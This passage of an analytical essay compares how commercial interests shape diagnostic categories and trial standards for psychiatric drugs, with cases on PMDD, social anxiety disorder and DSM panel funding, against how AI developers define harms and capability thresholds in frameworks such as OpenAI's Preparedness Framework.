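# How commercial incentives shape what counts as a safe or beneficial AI system

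## How definitions and tests decide what can be sold as safe or effective

Before a company can sell a product as safe or effective, someone has to decide what counts as a harm or a benefit, how to test for it, and what result is good enough. The company has a financial interest in each decision and often makes some of them itself. Over several decades, researchers and courts have shown how makers of psychiatric drugs influenced diagnostic categories, the design of trials and the standard for efficacy. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make the same kinds of decisions when they judge whether a model is safe to release.

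Both fields lack a physical measurement that would settle the matter. *How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders* contrasts psychiatry with high blood pressure, which a doctor can diagnose by taking a reading and comparing it with a fixed value. In Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a former member of the committee planning the next edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual writes that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker (a biological sign that a laboratory can measure), apart from certain proteins in Alzheimer's disease. Psychiatrists therefore define a disorder by a list of symptoms with a cut-off, and measure improvement by a change in score on a rating scale. According to *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning*, the line between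 illness and health can be arbitrary because emotions and behaviour run along a continuum with few natural gaps. Where the line falls determines whether milder cases count as illness, though someone with severe depression is ill wherever it is drawn.

AI safety has no agreed physical measure. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear consensus among practitioners or academics on what makes an AI system safe. The standard engineering definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard that *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes as its starting point. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, but somebody still has to decide which risks are tolerable.

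### How a psychiatric drug reaches the market

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which lists mental disorders and the criteria for diagnosing each one. The current edition lists nine symptoms of major depressive disorder, among them low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and thoughts of death. To qualify for the diagnosis, a patient must have at least five of these during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause real distress or interfere with daily life. If the threshold were four symptoms, more people would qualify, even if nobody's symptoms had changed.

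The manual gives no advice on treatment. Its purposes, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Frequently Asked Questions*, include giving clinicians and researchers a common language and helping in the development of medications. Insurers also use it to decide whether to cover care, according to KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window* (March 2026). The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a place for biomarkers in later editions. But the association's own paper on biomarkers emphasised that they are not ready for widespread use, KFF Health News noted, so diagnosis will keep relying on lists of symptoms for a while.

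In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for an indication, the condition for which the company may then sell it. A regulation quoted in the FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018) requires the label to name a "recognized disease or condition" and requires adequate and well-controlled studies to support every indication on it. The FDA doesn't endorse a particular source for disease names, but its *Major Depressive Disorder* (2018), nonbinding draft advice to companies, recommends testing drugs for depression in patients who meet the DSM criteria. A change to those criteria can therefore change who enters a trial and, later, which patients a company may advertise a drug for.

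The indication can also be broader than what the trials tested. If a company tested a drug only in people with a moderate form of a disease, the FDA may still approve it for a wider group when its reviewers think the evidence applies to that group. For a chronic condition such as depression, the indication generally doesn't mention that the trials were short, unless the agency has a concern about longer use. Doctors can find that information in the label's clinical studies section.

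The evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparator, which may be a placebo (a dummy pill) or a rival drug. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference at the end that is too large to be due to chance comes from the treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the clinicians who rate them know who is taking what. Before the trial begins, the sponsor (the company that pays for the trial and sells the product) names a primary outcome, the measure that determines whether the trial succeeds. For depression, the FDA accepts a score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale or the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, which a clinician calculates by interviewing the patient and adding up points for symptoms such as sadness and sleeplessness. The FDA considers six to eight weeks long enough for trials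 of conventional antidepressants.

Depressed patients on a placebo improve a great deal. Some would have recovered anyway, some respond to hope or to attention from staff, and many enrolled at their worst and return towards their usual state. The FDA observes that improvement on placebo is often larger than the extra improvement on the drug, and that about half of all trials of effective antidepressants fail to show that the drug beats a placebo. A trial that finds a new drug about as good as an old one proves little, because the old one might not have beaten a placebo in that trial. The European regulator's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment of depression* (EMA, 2024) keeps the placebo group and strongly recommends adding a standard drug as a second comparator.

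The FDA long required two successful trials by default. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported in February that the agency would now accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence in most cases. Draft guidance along the same lines followed, which the law firm Arnold & Porter analysed in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). At the usual statistical cut-off, an ineffective drug beats placebo by chance in about one trial in 40, but in two trials out of two only about once in 1,600 attempts. What the FDA accepts as confirmatory evidence will determine how much of the second trial's protection against chance results it replaces.

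A large enough trial can succeed on a very small benefit, so researchers also report an effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the spread of individual results (the standard deviation):

effect size = (average improvement on drug − average improvement on comparator) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose patients on a drug improve by 11 points on the Hamilton scale and patients on placebo by 9, with a standard deviation of 8. The effect size is (11 − 9) ÷ 8 = 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve and one patient is picked at random from each group, the patient on the drug will have improved more about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 for a drug no better than placebo. A sponsor that recruits a more uniform group of patients, with a standard deviation of 5, gets an effect size of 0.4 from the same two-point difference. No formula determines what effect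 size is large enough, and the FDA acknowledges that "response" and "partial response" have no universally accepted cut-offs.

### How a developer judges an AI model

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need nothing like FDA approval to release a model in the United States. Each relies largely on its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These policies center on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Safeguards are meant to stop a capable model from causing harm, for example by filtering its answers, monitoring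 its users or restricting access to it.

A developer may also consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what competitors' models and existing tools already pose. By this measure, a dangerous model can add very little risk if a competitor has already released a similar one.

Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. A model's score also depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts it gets. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) likens benchmarks to experiments on laboratory mice, which other researchers can repeat but which may be a poor guide to mice in the wild. People use released models in situations that no test author thought of. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports on its tests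 and safeguards. If the model were a drug, its developer would be the sponsor, run many of the trials and do much of the regulator's job.

*The Conscience Fallacy* argues that the frameworks provide security under the name of safety. It defines security as enforcing a policy that its owner wrote, whereas safety depends on the risk a society is willing to tolerate. A developer can therefore show that its model stayed within the policy's boundary without showing that the boundary is in the right place. The paper grants that a boundary can still reduce real risk, for instance by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. Drug regulators also work from limits that somebody chose, but the FDA, unlike an AI developer, does not sell the product it evaluates.

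The sums at stake are large. A 2018 World Health Organization fact sheet, cited by the FDA, put the number of people with depression at more than 300 million, and patients often take antidepressants for six months or longer. Approval for a new indication can let a drugmaker sell to a market of that size, and a failed trial can prevent it. In AI, OpenAI's revenue was running at an estimated $50 billion or so a year in 2026, up from $2 billion in 2023, according to *OpenAI*, a company profile by the investor-research site Sacra. A high benchmark score helps a developer win customers, but a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may have to delay it, add safeguards or release it more narrowly.

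### Four points where a commercial interest can enter

Definitions first affect what can be sold when someone chooses which disorders or harms to name. A company will struggle to get a drug approved for a condition that psychiatrists do not recognise, and an AI developer has no threshold for a harm that its framework leaves out. Drug companies have paid members of DSM panels, which raises the question of who influences the list of disorders in psychiatry. In AI, the developer writes the list of harms, as OpenAI does with its severe harms.

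Records can miss a harm even when everyone agrees it should be tracked. In a drug trial, someone has to choose a term for what happened to a patient, and a vague enough term can hide a suicide attempt among the minor side effects. When a chatbot company counts users in distress, the total depends on which conversations it decides qualify.

Companies have even more room to favor their own products when they design the tests. The sponsor of a drug trial must choose a comparator, a dose, a length and a primary outcome, and it can test a rival drug at a dose too low to work well or too high for patients to tolerate. Similarly, an AI developer running a benchmark can give its own model more attempts or better tools than a competing model.

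Whether a product passes also depends on where the pass mark is set. An effect size of 0.25 is a success if a drug only has to beat placebo, but may be a failure if patients have to notice the difference, so a drug company benefits from a low pass mark. An AI developer benefits from a high capability threshold, because it would usually prefer its product to score below the threshold.

### The widening of "safety" in AI

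Fearnley and Habli argue that the definition of an unsafe AI system has grown, though one might expect it to shrink if sellers always got their way. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how harm-related concepts, such as mental disorder, expand over time. A concept creeps horizontally when it takes in new kinds of things and vertically when it takes in milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It has since expanded horizontally to include adults at work and messages online, and vertically to include single or unintentional acts.

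One baseline for AI safety comes from safety engineering, where safety traditionally concerns harm to human health, property and the environment. The word now also covers systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk, such as humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. It has also expanded to include harms less severe than death, injury and severe trauma, such as harm to the emotional wellbeing of people who become dependent on a chatbot.

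The evidence consists of examples from government papers, research articles and the European Union's AI Act, which show that official bodies and researchers use the wider meanings, but not how often. Which meanings count as wider also depends on the starting point. Someone who traces AI safety back to early worries about superintelligent machines would call existential risk the original meaning and biased hiring software a later addition. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology, which can cause harms that older systems could not, and they avoid calling the change progress or decline. Others welcome a broad meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, include any work that prevents or reduces harm from AI. Critics reply that a field responsible for everything cannot do its job. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, compares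 the broad meaning to making a workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well.

A wider definition usually brings a drug company more potential customers, but it mostly brings an AI developer more tests and more ways to fail, so developers are likely to favour a narrow one. A broad, vague term can also help a seller, though. Fearnley and Habli cite research on "safetywashing", in which a developer presents gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. Governments also change what counts as safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute once counted systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among its concerns. *The Conscience Fallacy* recounts that in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to national security and crime.

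### Influence, fraud and the grades of evidence

Commercial influence can shape a trial's results without anyone inventing data, hiding results or lying about them. Each choice may be defensible on its own, and every number in the final report may be correct. The people making the choices may also be acting in good faith, since those who believe in their product tend to think the comparison that flatters it is the sensible one. The FDA tries to limit one form of this influence by asking sponsors for a detailed analysis plan before the trial starts. Sponsors who submit the plan after enrolling patients should document that they did not write or change it when they had access to the efficacy data.

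Accusations of influence are easy to make, and the evidence behind them varies a lot in strength. It comes in four grades, with the strongest first:

1. Internal documents that show intent. An email in which a manager asks for a certain trial design because it will favour the product leaves little to argue about. Such documents mostly come out in lawsuits, so a young industry may have few of them whatever its conduct.
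2. A statistical link between sponsor and result. Hiscott reports strong general correlations between industry funding and conclusions that suit the industry. A correlation over many studies is hard to put down to chance, but it leaves the cause open: companies may also prefer to pay for trials they expect to win.
3. A company's own statement that competition drove a change. Here the company admits the motive in public, but it also picks the words and may have reasons for them. Hiscott mentions a cynical reading of AI leaders' warnings about their own products, in which they stress the danger so as to look like the only people who can handle it.
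4. A financial tie or suggestive timing alone. A financial tie is a payment or holding that links a person who judges a product to a company that sells it. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, where 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point taken funding from big technology companies or worked for them. When nearly everyone has a tie, the tie alone cannot show whose judgement it bent.

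## Diagnostic categories: premenstrual dysphoric disorder, social anxiety disorder and the DSM panels

A company whose drug patent is about to expire has a strong interest in finding another disorder the drug can treat. Critics who accuse drug companies of inventing illnesses often cite premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD). Women with PMDD have severe irritability, low mood or anxiety in the week or so before each period and recover within a few days of its start. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the treatment of premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD)* (2011) estimates that 70 to 90 percent of women of reproductive age notice some premenstrual symptoms, 20 to 40 percent have the more bothersome premenstrual syndrome (PMS), and up to 8 percent have PMDD. For a company permitted to sell a drug only for PMDD, women whose symptoms fall just short of that diagnosis are therefore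 a much larger group of possible customers.

### A diagnosis older than the drug

Physicians described premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) long before anyone had an antidepressant to sell for it. Jean Endicott's *History, Evolution, and Diagnosis of Premenstrual Dysphoric Disorder* (2000) traces its modern form to 1931, when R. T. Frank wrote about 15 women with what he called premenstrual tension. Endicott, a psychologist at Columbia University, wrote the history for a meeting supported by Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, but its dates are public record. In 1987 the American Psychiatric Association printed criteria for "late luteal phase dysphoric disorder" in an appendix to the DSM, as a proposal needing more research. The FDA approved Prozac (fluoxetine) for depression that December. Psychiatrists wrote the criteria before the drug went on sale in the United States, so a wish to prolong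 its earnings can hardly explain them. DSM-IV (1994) changed the name to PMDD and added one symptom.

The DSM-IV criteria were fairly strict. A woman had to have at least five of 11 symptoms before most of her periods over the past year, including at least one of four mood symptoms. The symptoms had to interfere markedly with work, school or relationships, and could not be just a worsening of another disorder. She also had to confirm the pattern by rating her symptoms every day for two cycles, because too many women qualify when they rate past months from memory. According to Endicott, no other diagnosis in the manual required daily records. But a doctor could make a provisional diagnosis, and prescribe a drug, before the ratings were complete.

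In the work group that reviewed the evidence for DSM-IV, some members wanted the diagnosis in the main text, some wanted it in the appendix and some wanted it left out. The association compromised by naming PMDD in the main text as an example of an unspecified depressive disorder and leaving the criteria in the appendix.

### The meeting of 1998 and the FDA's approval

In October 1998 sixteen experts, chaired by Endicott, met in Washington to consider whether PMDD was a distinct disorder. Lilly helped pay for the meeting and sent at least four representatives, and FDA staff also attended, according to The Nation's *A Disease for Every Pill*. The experts concluded that the disorder was distinct, and most thought the evidence supported treating it with drugs like Prozac. In the published version, *Is premenstrual dysphoric disorder a distinct clinical entity?*, Endicott, Amsterdam and colleagues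 (1999) asked whether the evidence supported the concept well enough to allow treatments to be evaluated. A drug regulator would need that answer before considering Lilly's application.

The application came before a committee of outside advisers in November 1999. The transcript, FDA's *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (1999), records that Thomas Laughren, who led the agency's psychiatric drug team, raised the appendix as a possible problem. He said the FDA liked a new indication to have some acceptance in the field and reasonably well-accepted criteria. He also mentioned many companies were interested in an indication for PMS as a whole.

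Endicott answered on Lilly's behalf. Meir Steiner, another of the sixteen experts, came with Lilly's team to take questions. Two of the three specialists the FDA had invited to help its committee had also signed the paper from the 1998 meeting. Such overlaps can occur in a small field without anyone arranging them, but the committee was getting little fresh opinion. It voted unanimously for approval.

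Lilly's evidence that fluoxetine worked was decent, though thin in places. An FDA (2000) statement described two placebo-controlled trials, one with 320 patients and one with 19, in which each woman took the drug for three months and placebo for three. Fluoxetine worked better than placebo in both. Laughren had asked why the main analyses counted only the mood questions, three out of seven on one scale and four out of 16 on the other, when a depression trial would normally use the whole scale.

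Endicott told the committee that 31 of 32 published studies had found a benefit from selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac. That success rate is remarkably high, since about half of all trials of effective antidepressants in depression fail. However, some of the 32 studies had no placebo group, and the count excludes any unpublished failures. A psychiatrist who had chaired the association's work group on the disorder gave a more modest summary in Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Recommends Fluoxetine for PMDD* (1999), saying that SSRIs controlled the mood symptoms in about 60 percent of patients and that a sizable group did not improve.

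The FDA approved fluoxetine for PMDD in July 2000, while the criteria were still in the appendix. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ad Refuels Debate Over Severe PMS Disorder* (2001), Darrel Regier, the association's research director, called it the agency's first approval of a drug for a "nonofficial diagnosis" and said the association supported the decision because it would stimulate research. The psychiatrist Sally Severino told the newspaper that the cart was before the horse, and that constant advertising made people believe in a condition that was not valid. Severino had also signed the 1999 paper, so either the experts' consensus had been weaker than it seemed or she had since changed her mind.

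### What the indication was worth

Eli Lilly's Prozac brought in more than $2.6 billion in 2000, and its patent was due to expire in August 2001. Lilly told shareholders that launching a drug for PMDD was part of its preparations for the year of expiry, the Los Angeles Times reported. The drug, Sarafem, was Prozac in a pink and lavender capsule. Because the FDA had approved a new use, Lilly expected protection for Sarafem until 2007. Both brands cost about $100 a month. Once generic fluoxetine pushed down the price of Prozac, Lilly could keep charging more for the same chemical as Sarafem.

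Women could already get the drug before the approval. A psychiatrist also trained in gynaecology said in Psychiatric News that doctors like her had been prescribing SSRIs for premenstrual problems for ten years. But the approval allowed Lilly to advertise. Between Sarafem's launch in July 2000 and the end of January 2001, Lilly spent more than $16 million promoting it to doctors, and in the last four of those months it also spent $17 million on advertising to consumers. Sales over the whole period were a little over $19 million, from about 202,000 prescriptions. Lilly therefore spent more on promotion than it received from sales, which makes sense if it expected several years of protected sales to follow.

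In the best-known television advertisement, a woman struggles to pull a shopping trolley free while a voice suggests that she may have PMDD rather than PMS. The FDA objected that the advertisement was aimed at women with ordinary PMS and trivialised the disorder, and Lilly withdrew it. *Disease Mongering in Drug Promotion* (Mintzes, 2006) cites a survey of women aged 14 to 24 in which 6 percent met the criteria for PMDD and another 19 percent came close. Widening the diagnosis to include the second group would make the market about four times as large. Mintzes noted that even the 6 percent was probably too high, because the women answered from memory instead of keeping daily diaries.

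Lilly's spokeswoman defended the new name by saying that women with PMDD do not think of themselves as depressed and wanted a treatment with its own identity. Vince Parry, a branding consultant who worked on the campaign, described it to The Nation as "fostering the creation of a condition and aligning it with a product". Parry, however, had a reason to make the achievement sound large. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Profitably Inventing New Diseases* (2003) pointed out that he had also written about the technique in a trade magazine whose readers were potential clients.

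The evidence that commercial motives drove the launch and its timing is a fairly explicit statement by the company itself, which is evidence of the third grade. The more serious charge, that Lilly bought recognition of the disorder, rests only on evidence of the fourth grade, which is that Lilly paid for a meeting held at a convenient time. No internal document has surfaced that shows Lilly planning what the sixteen experts would conclude.

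### Europe's objection, and why it changed its mind

European regulators rejected the same indication in 2003. They wrote that PMDD was "not a well-established disease entity across Europe" and feared that women with milder symptoms would be misdiagnosed and take fluoxetine for years. Moynihan reported in *Controversial disease dropped from Prozac product information* that Lilly had to remove PMDD from the conditions listed in Prozac's European product information. Some researchers welcomed the decision and called the disorder an invented illness.

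By 2011 the European Medicines Agency had reversed its view of the diagnosis. In its guideline, the agency cited "substantial research data" for PMDD as a severe condition that requires treatment, and told companies to select trial patients by the DSM-IV criteria, with two cycles of daily ratings. The agency accepted the disorder before any drug was approved for it in the European Union. Lilly's expected protection for Sarafem had ended by then, so saving Prozac could no longer be the motive. Other companies still had an interest, since regulators elsewhere had approved several antidepressants and hormonal products for PMDD.

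The American Psychiatric Association moved PMDD into the main text in DSM-5 (2013). Hartlage and two colleagues (2014) replied to the main objections, including the charge that drug companies had invented the disorder. Hartlage and Steiner, who had appeared for Lilly in 1999, had both helped write the scientific case for the new category. One of Hartlage's co-authors on the reply had a research grant from Lilly, while Hartlage reported no conflict of interest.

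Her best evidence does not depend on who funded the research. Some early drug trials for premenstrual symptoms had no company funding. When researchers stopped women's hormonal cycles and then gave them back oestrogen or progesterone, symptoms appeared only in the women with PMDD. Advertising would not produce that result. Fluoxetine also works when women take it only in the days before a period, whereas patients with depression take it daily for weeks before it has its full effect. Relief from a drug matters to the patient, but it is weaker evidence that a disorder is distinct, because SSRIs help with several conditions.

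Hartlage's reply on financial ties is less convincing. She argued that a few members of the DSM subcommittee did no research with drug companies, and that their agreement with the others should make the result more credible. In saying so, she conceded that most members did.

The criteria also became slightly looser. DSM-IV required marked interference with a woman's life, while DSM-5 accepts either interference or "clinically significant distress". More women can qualify under the second wording, but nothing ties the change to a company, and the manual uses similar language for many disorders. The World Health Organization has since listed PMDD among gynaecological conditions in its own classification, according to *Understanding premenstrual dysphoric disorder from a psychosomatic and a sensory perspective*. The charge that the disorder was invented now looks wrong, since it is still recognised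 after Lilly lost interest in it. Lilly's money probably brought forward the drug's approval, and the company certainly paid to make the condition famous.

### Social anxiety disorder and paroxetine

Social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being watched or judged by others, already had a place in the manual, where the American Psychiatric Association had listed it since 1980 as social phobia. But estimates of how many people had it rose steeply. In the early 1980s the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, a large American survey based on the 1980 criteria, found that fewer than 3 percent of people had ever had the disorder. About a decade later the National Comorbidity Survey found 13 percent. Between the two surveys, the association had broadened the criteria, and the later survey's interviewers asked about more kinds of social situations.

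The cut-off alone can make as much difference. In 1994 the psychiatrist Murray Stein and two colleagues published a telephone survey of social anxiety among residents of Winnipeg, Canada. They counted cases several times from the same answers, each time changing how much distress or disruption a person needed to report. The share of people who qualified ranged from 1.9 percent to 18.7 percent.

All these surveys came before the FDA had approved any drug for the disorder. A company seeking a large market did not have to lobby for new criteria, because a high prevalence estimate was already in print. According to Lane's *GlaxoSmithKline plc*, Paxil (paroxetine), made by SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline, ranked third in sales among the SSRIs in 1999. In May of that year the FDA approved it for social anxiety disorder, making it the only drug with that approval.

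An awareness campaign followed. According to Mother Jones' *Disorders Made to Order*, public-relations firms in such campaigns usually publicise alarming statistics from company-sponsored studies, and patient groups, many of them subsidised by drug companies, supply people willing to tell their stories. KFF Health News' *Mental Health Advocates, Researchers Worry that GSK Is ‘Selling’ Social Anxiety Disorder* reported 50 media stories about social anxiety in 1997 and 1998 and more than a billion "references" in 1999. The two figures are not comparable, because the second must count something else, probably the people who might have seen each story. However, 96 percent of the 1999 coverage mentioned that Paxil was the first and only approved drug, which suggests that someone supplied reporters with that sales point.

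Paxil's sales rose 18 percent in 2000, and it overtook its rivals in new retail prescriptions. Its product director, Barry Brand, told a trade journal that it was "every marketer's dream" to find an unknown market and develop it, and that his team had done so with social anxiety disorder. The Seattle Times' *Drug company sells public on social anxiety* (2001) reported both his remark and the concern of Rex Cowdry, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, who feared that companies' efforts to broaden the market would draw attention away from people truly disabled by mental illness.

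Brand's remark is evidence of the third grade, but only about the market. He claimed only to have found customers, and the definition of the disorder had widened before his campaign began. Drug companies argue that advertising reaches people who have suffered for years without knowing that a treatment exists, and that was surely true for some people with severe social anxiety. Other new patients may have been merely shy. Someone would have had to assess the new patients independently to tell how many of each there were, because sales figures do not distinguish between them.

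### Financial ties on the DSM panels

If companies can profit from the manual's definitions, it matters who writes them. In 2006, the psychologist Lisa Cosgrove and three colleagues published the first count of panel members' financial ties. The American Psychiatric Association had not required the people who wrote DSM-IV to disclose such ties, so the team identified them from public sources such as the disclosures in journal articles. Of 170 panel members, 95 (56 percent) had at least one financial tie to a drug company, including every member of the panels for mood disorders and for psychotic disorders.

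The association then made disclosure compulsory for DSM-5. Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012), in *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*, examined the 141 members of its 13 panels and the 29 members of the task force that oversaw them. On the task force, 69 percent had industry ties, up from 57 percent for DSM-IV. Most members had ties on about three-quarters of the panels. The share had fallen to 67 percent on the mood disorders panel and 83 percent on the psychotic disorders panel, but all seven members of the sleep disorders panel had ties. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* adds that Lilly and Pfizer, which both sold drugs for depression, each had ties to five of the 12 people on the mood disorders panel.

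The association's rules let a panel member receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. The rules did not cover unrestricted research grants. Members could report paid speaking for a company as "honoraria", and none declared membership of a speakers' bureau, a group of doctors a company pays to talk about its products. Cosgrove and Krimsky searched elsewhere and found that 15 percent of the panel members had disclosed a place on a speakers' bureau or company advisory board.

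In 2022 the American Psychiatric Association published a revision, DSM-5-TR, without posting its contributors' disclosures. For *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), Davis, Diianni and colleagues used Open Payments, a public database in which US law requires companies to report what they pay doctors. Of the 168 people on the panels and task force, 92 were physicians based in the United States and so could appear in the database. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of the 92 (60 percent) received payments totaling $14.2 million.

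A few people received most of this money. The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding* reported that the 12-person group responsible for movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million, including $2.7 million for one member. About 70 percent of the total was research funding. BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* reported that the most common payment was for food and drink, and that the only two task force members with payments received $196 and $793 over the whole period. The 60 percent figure does not distinguish between large and small payments, and Aaron Mitchell, a researcher outside the study, told The Transmitter he suspected many of the doctors had received no more than a free meal.

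The association replied that the decision-makers for DSM-5-TR could not accept more than $5,000 from industry and that an independent committee had reviewed everyone else's disclosures. The millions of dollars in the database do not necessarily contradict this, because the task force members were well below the limit and many of the payments may date from before the work began. The association also said that the submitted text did not discuss specific treatments for which companies might have funded research. That misses part of the concern, because a disorder's definition can help sell a drug even if it doesn't mention the drug.

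Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on movement disorders, argued that excluding experts with industry ties would make it hard or impossible to find people able to do the work. William Narrow, the former research director of DSM-5, had dealt with all of its work groups and said he saw no sign that they made decisions to benefit industry. Both men were defending their own work, but Narrow had seen the work groups firsthand, unlike the researchers who counted the payments.

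None of the three studies links a payment to a change in a criterion. Showing such a link would require comparing how panel members with and without industry ties argued or voted on the same proposal, and the association has not published the necessary records. Cosgrove said that her team was not accusing anyone of conscious wrongdoing and that the effect on the manual's content remained unclear. *DSM*, an article in the French drug bulletin Prescrire, goes further and cites the 2024 study as evidence of "persistent industry influence" over the manual, but a count of payments is evidence of the fourth grade and cannot establish that. The count does support Cosgrove's proposal to keep people with industry ties off the panels by default. Under the proposal, if the association could find no independent person with the necessary expertise, experts with ties could advise a panel but would have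 no say in its decisions.

### Money or attachment to ideas

Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV and later campaigned against DSM-5, thinks the panels erred because their members were too attached to their own ideas, not because they were trying to help drug companies. A specialist who has spent a career on one condition keeps meeting patients whom the current criteria miss and wants to include them, but rarely sees the healthy people who would then be diagnosed by mistake.

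*An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* suggests that Frances resented his exclusion from the work on DSM-5. If so, he had a motive to accuse the new panels of corruption, and the fact that he did not is some evidence in their favor. But he also led DSM-IV, and more than half of its panel members had financial ties to drug companies, so he has a reputation to protect when he says that money was not the problem.

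The history of PMDD fits his explanation well. Endicott had been pressing for recognition of the disorder for more than a decade before the 1998 meeting, and nothing suggests that Lilly had to persuade her. But a company that can choose which experts to support does not need to change their minds. Lilly's money gave Endicott a meeting with FDA staff in the audience, while Severino, who had doubts, had no such sponsor. A ban on financial ties would stop that kind of help, but it would not reduce the specialists' enthusiasm.

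DSM-5 also includes a new category, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, that drug companies' interests do not easily explain. In the years before DSM-5, American doctors had begun to diagnose bipolar disorder in many more children, often because of constant irritability and temper outbursts, and to treat them with antipsychotics. The association created the new category largely to give such children a different diagnosis. Several antipsychotics had FDA approval for bipolar disorder in young people, but no drug had approval for the new condition, so a panel working for drug companies would have left the diagnoses as they were. Frances opposed this category too, warning that it would turn ordinary temper tantrums into a mental disorder.

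## OpenAI's list of severe harms and its Critical threshold

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells AI models and also writes the list of harms it tests them for. The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes a widely used manual of mental disorders, sells no drugs, though many of its panel members have taken money from companies that do. OpenAI's list is the core of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In the second version, published in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four original categories of dangerous ability, but kept cybersecurity. In August 2026, the company warned that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached Critical, the highest danger level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It released Astra 27 days after the warning.

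### The definition and the five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model contributed to several hundred deaths, that harm would not meet the definition. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a high bar and says it deals with lesser harms by other means. For example, its tests of how models respond to users in mental distress are separate from the framework.

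A dangerous ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is a chain of causes that leads from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm at the end of the chain meets the definition.
4. Net new: people could not already bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
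5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It tests for these before major releases and prepares safeguards. A second list of five "Research Categories" covers abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to study these but sets no capability thresholds for them.

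The framework does not assess cybersecurity or persuasion against each criterion, but this is easy enough to do. Cybersecurity fairly clearly meets the criteria. The chain of causes is short: a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, someone uses it to shut down hospitals or power stations, and people die. Testers can measure the ability by checking whether a model can break into real software. A big enough attack on a power grid or the financial system could cause the required number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the harm would be immediate. Newness is the hardest criterion to meet, because hackers were attacking hospitals long before 2021, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.

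Persuasion fits the criteria less well, though not on every point. It is easy to imagine how it could cause severe harm, for example if a model talked millions of people out of a vaccine during an epidemic. Researchers can also measure persuasion, at least in part. Fortune (2025) mentioned work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But changing opinions in an experiment is very different from causing thousands of deaths, so such a test may not track the harm closely. Propaganda is old, but the allowance for scale and cost that helps cybersecurity qualify should also help persuasion, since a model can hold a million personal conversations at once. Persuasion may not meet the last criterion, because influence usually works slowly and opponents can answer it, though an election result is hard to undo.

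Persuasion most clearly fails the severity criterion. If a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the harm might be very grave, but nobody could measure it in deaths or dollars. OpenAI's choice of those two units therefore largely determined that persuasion would not qualify.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reading

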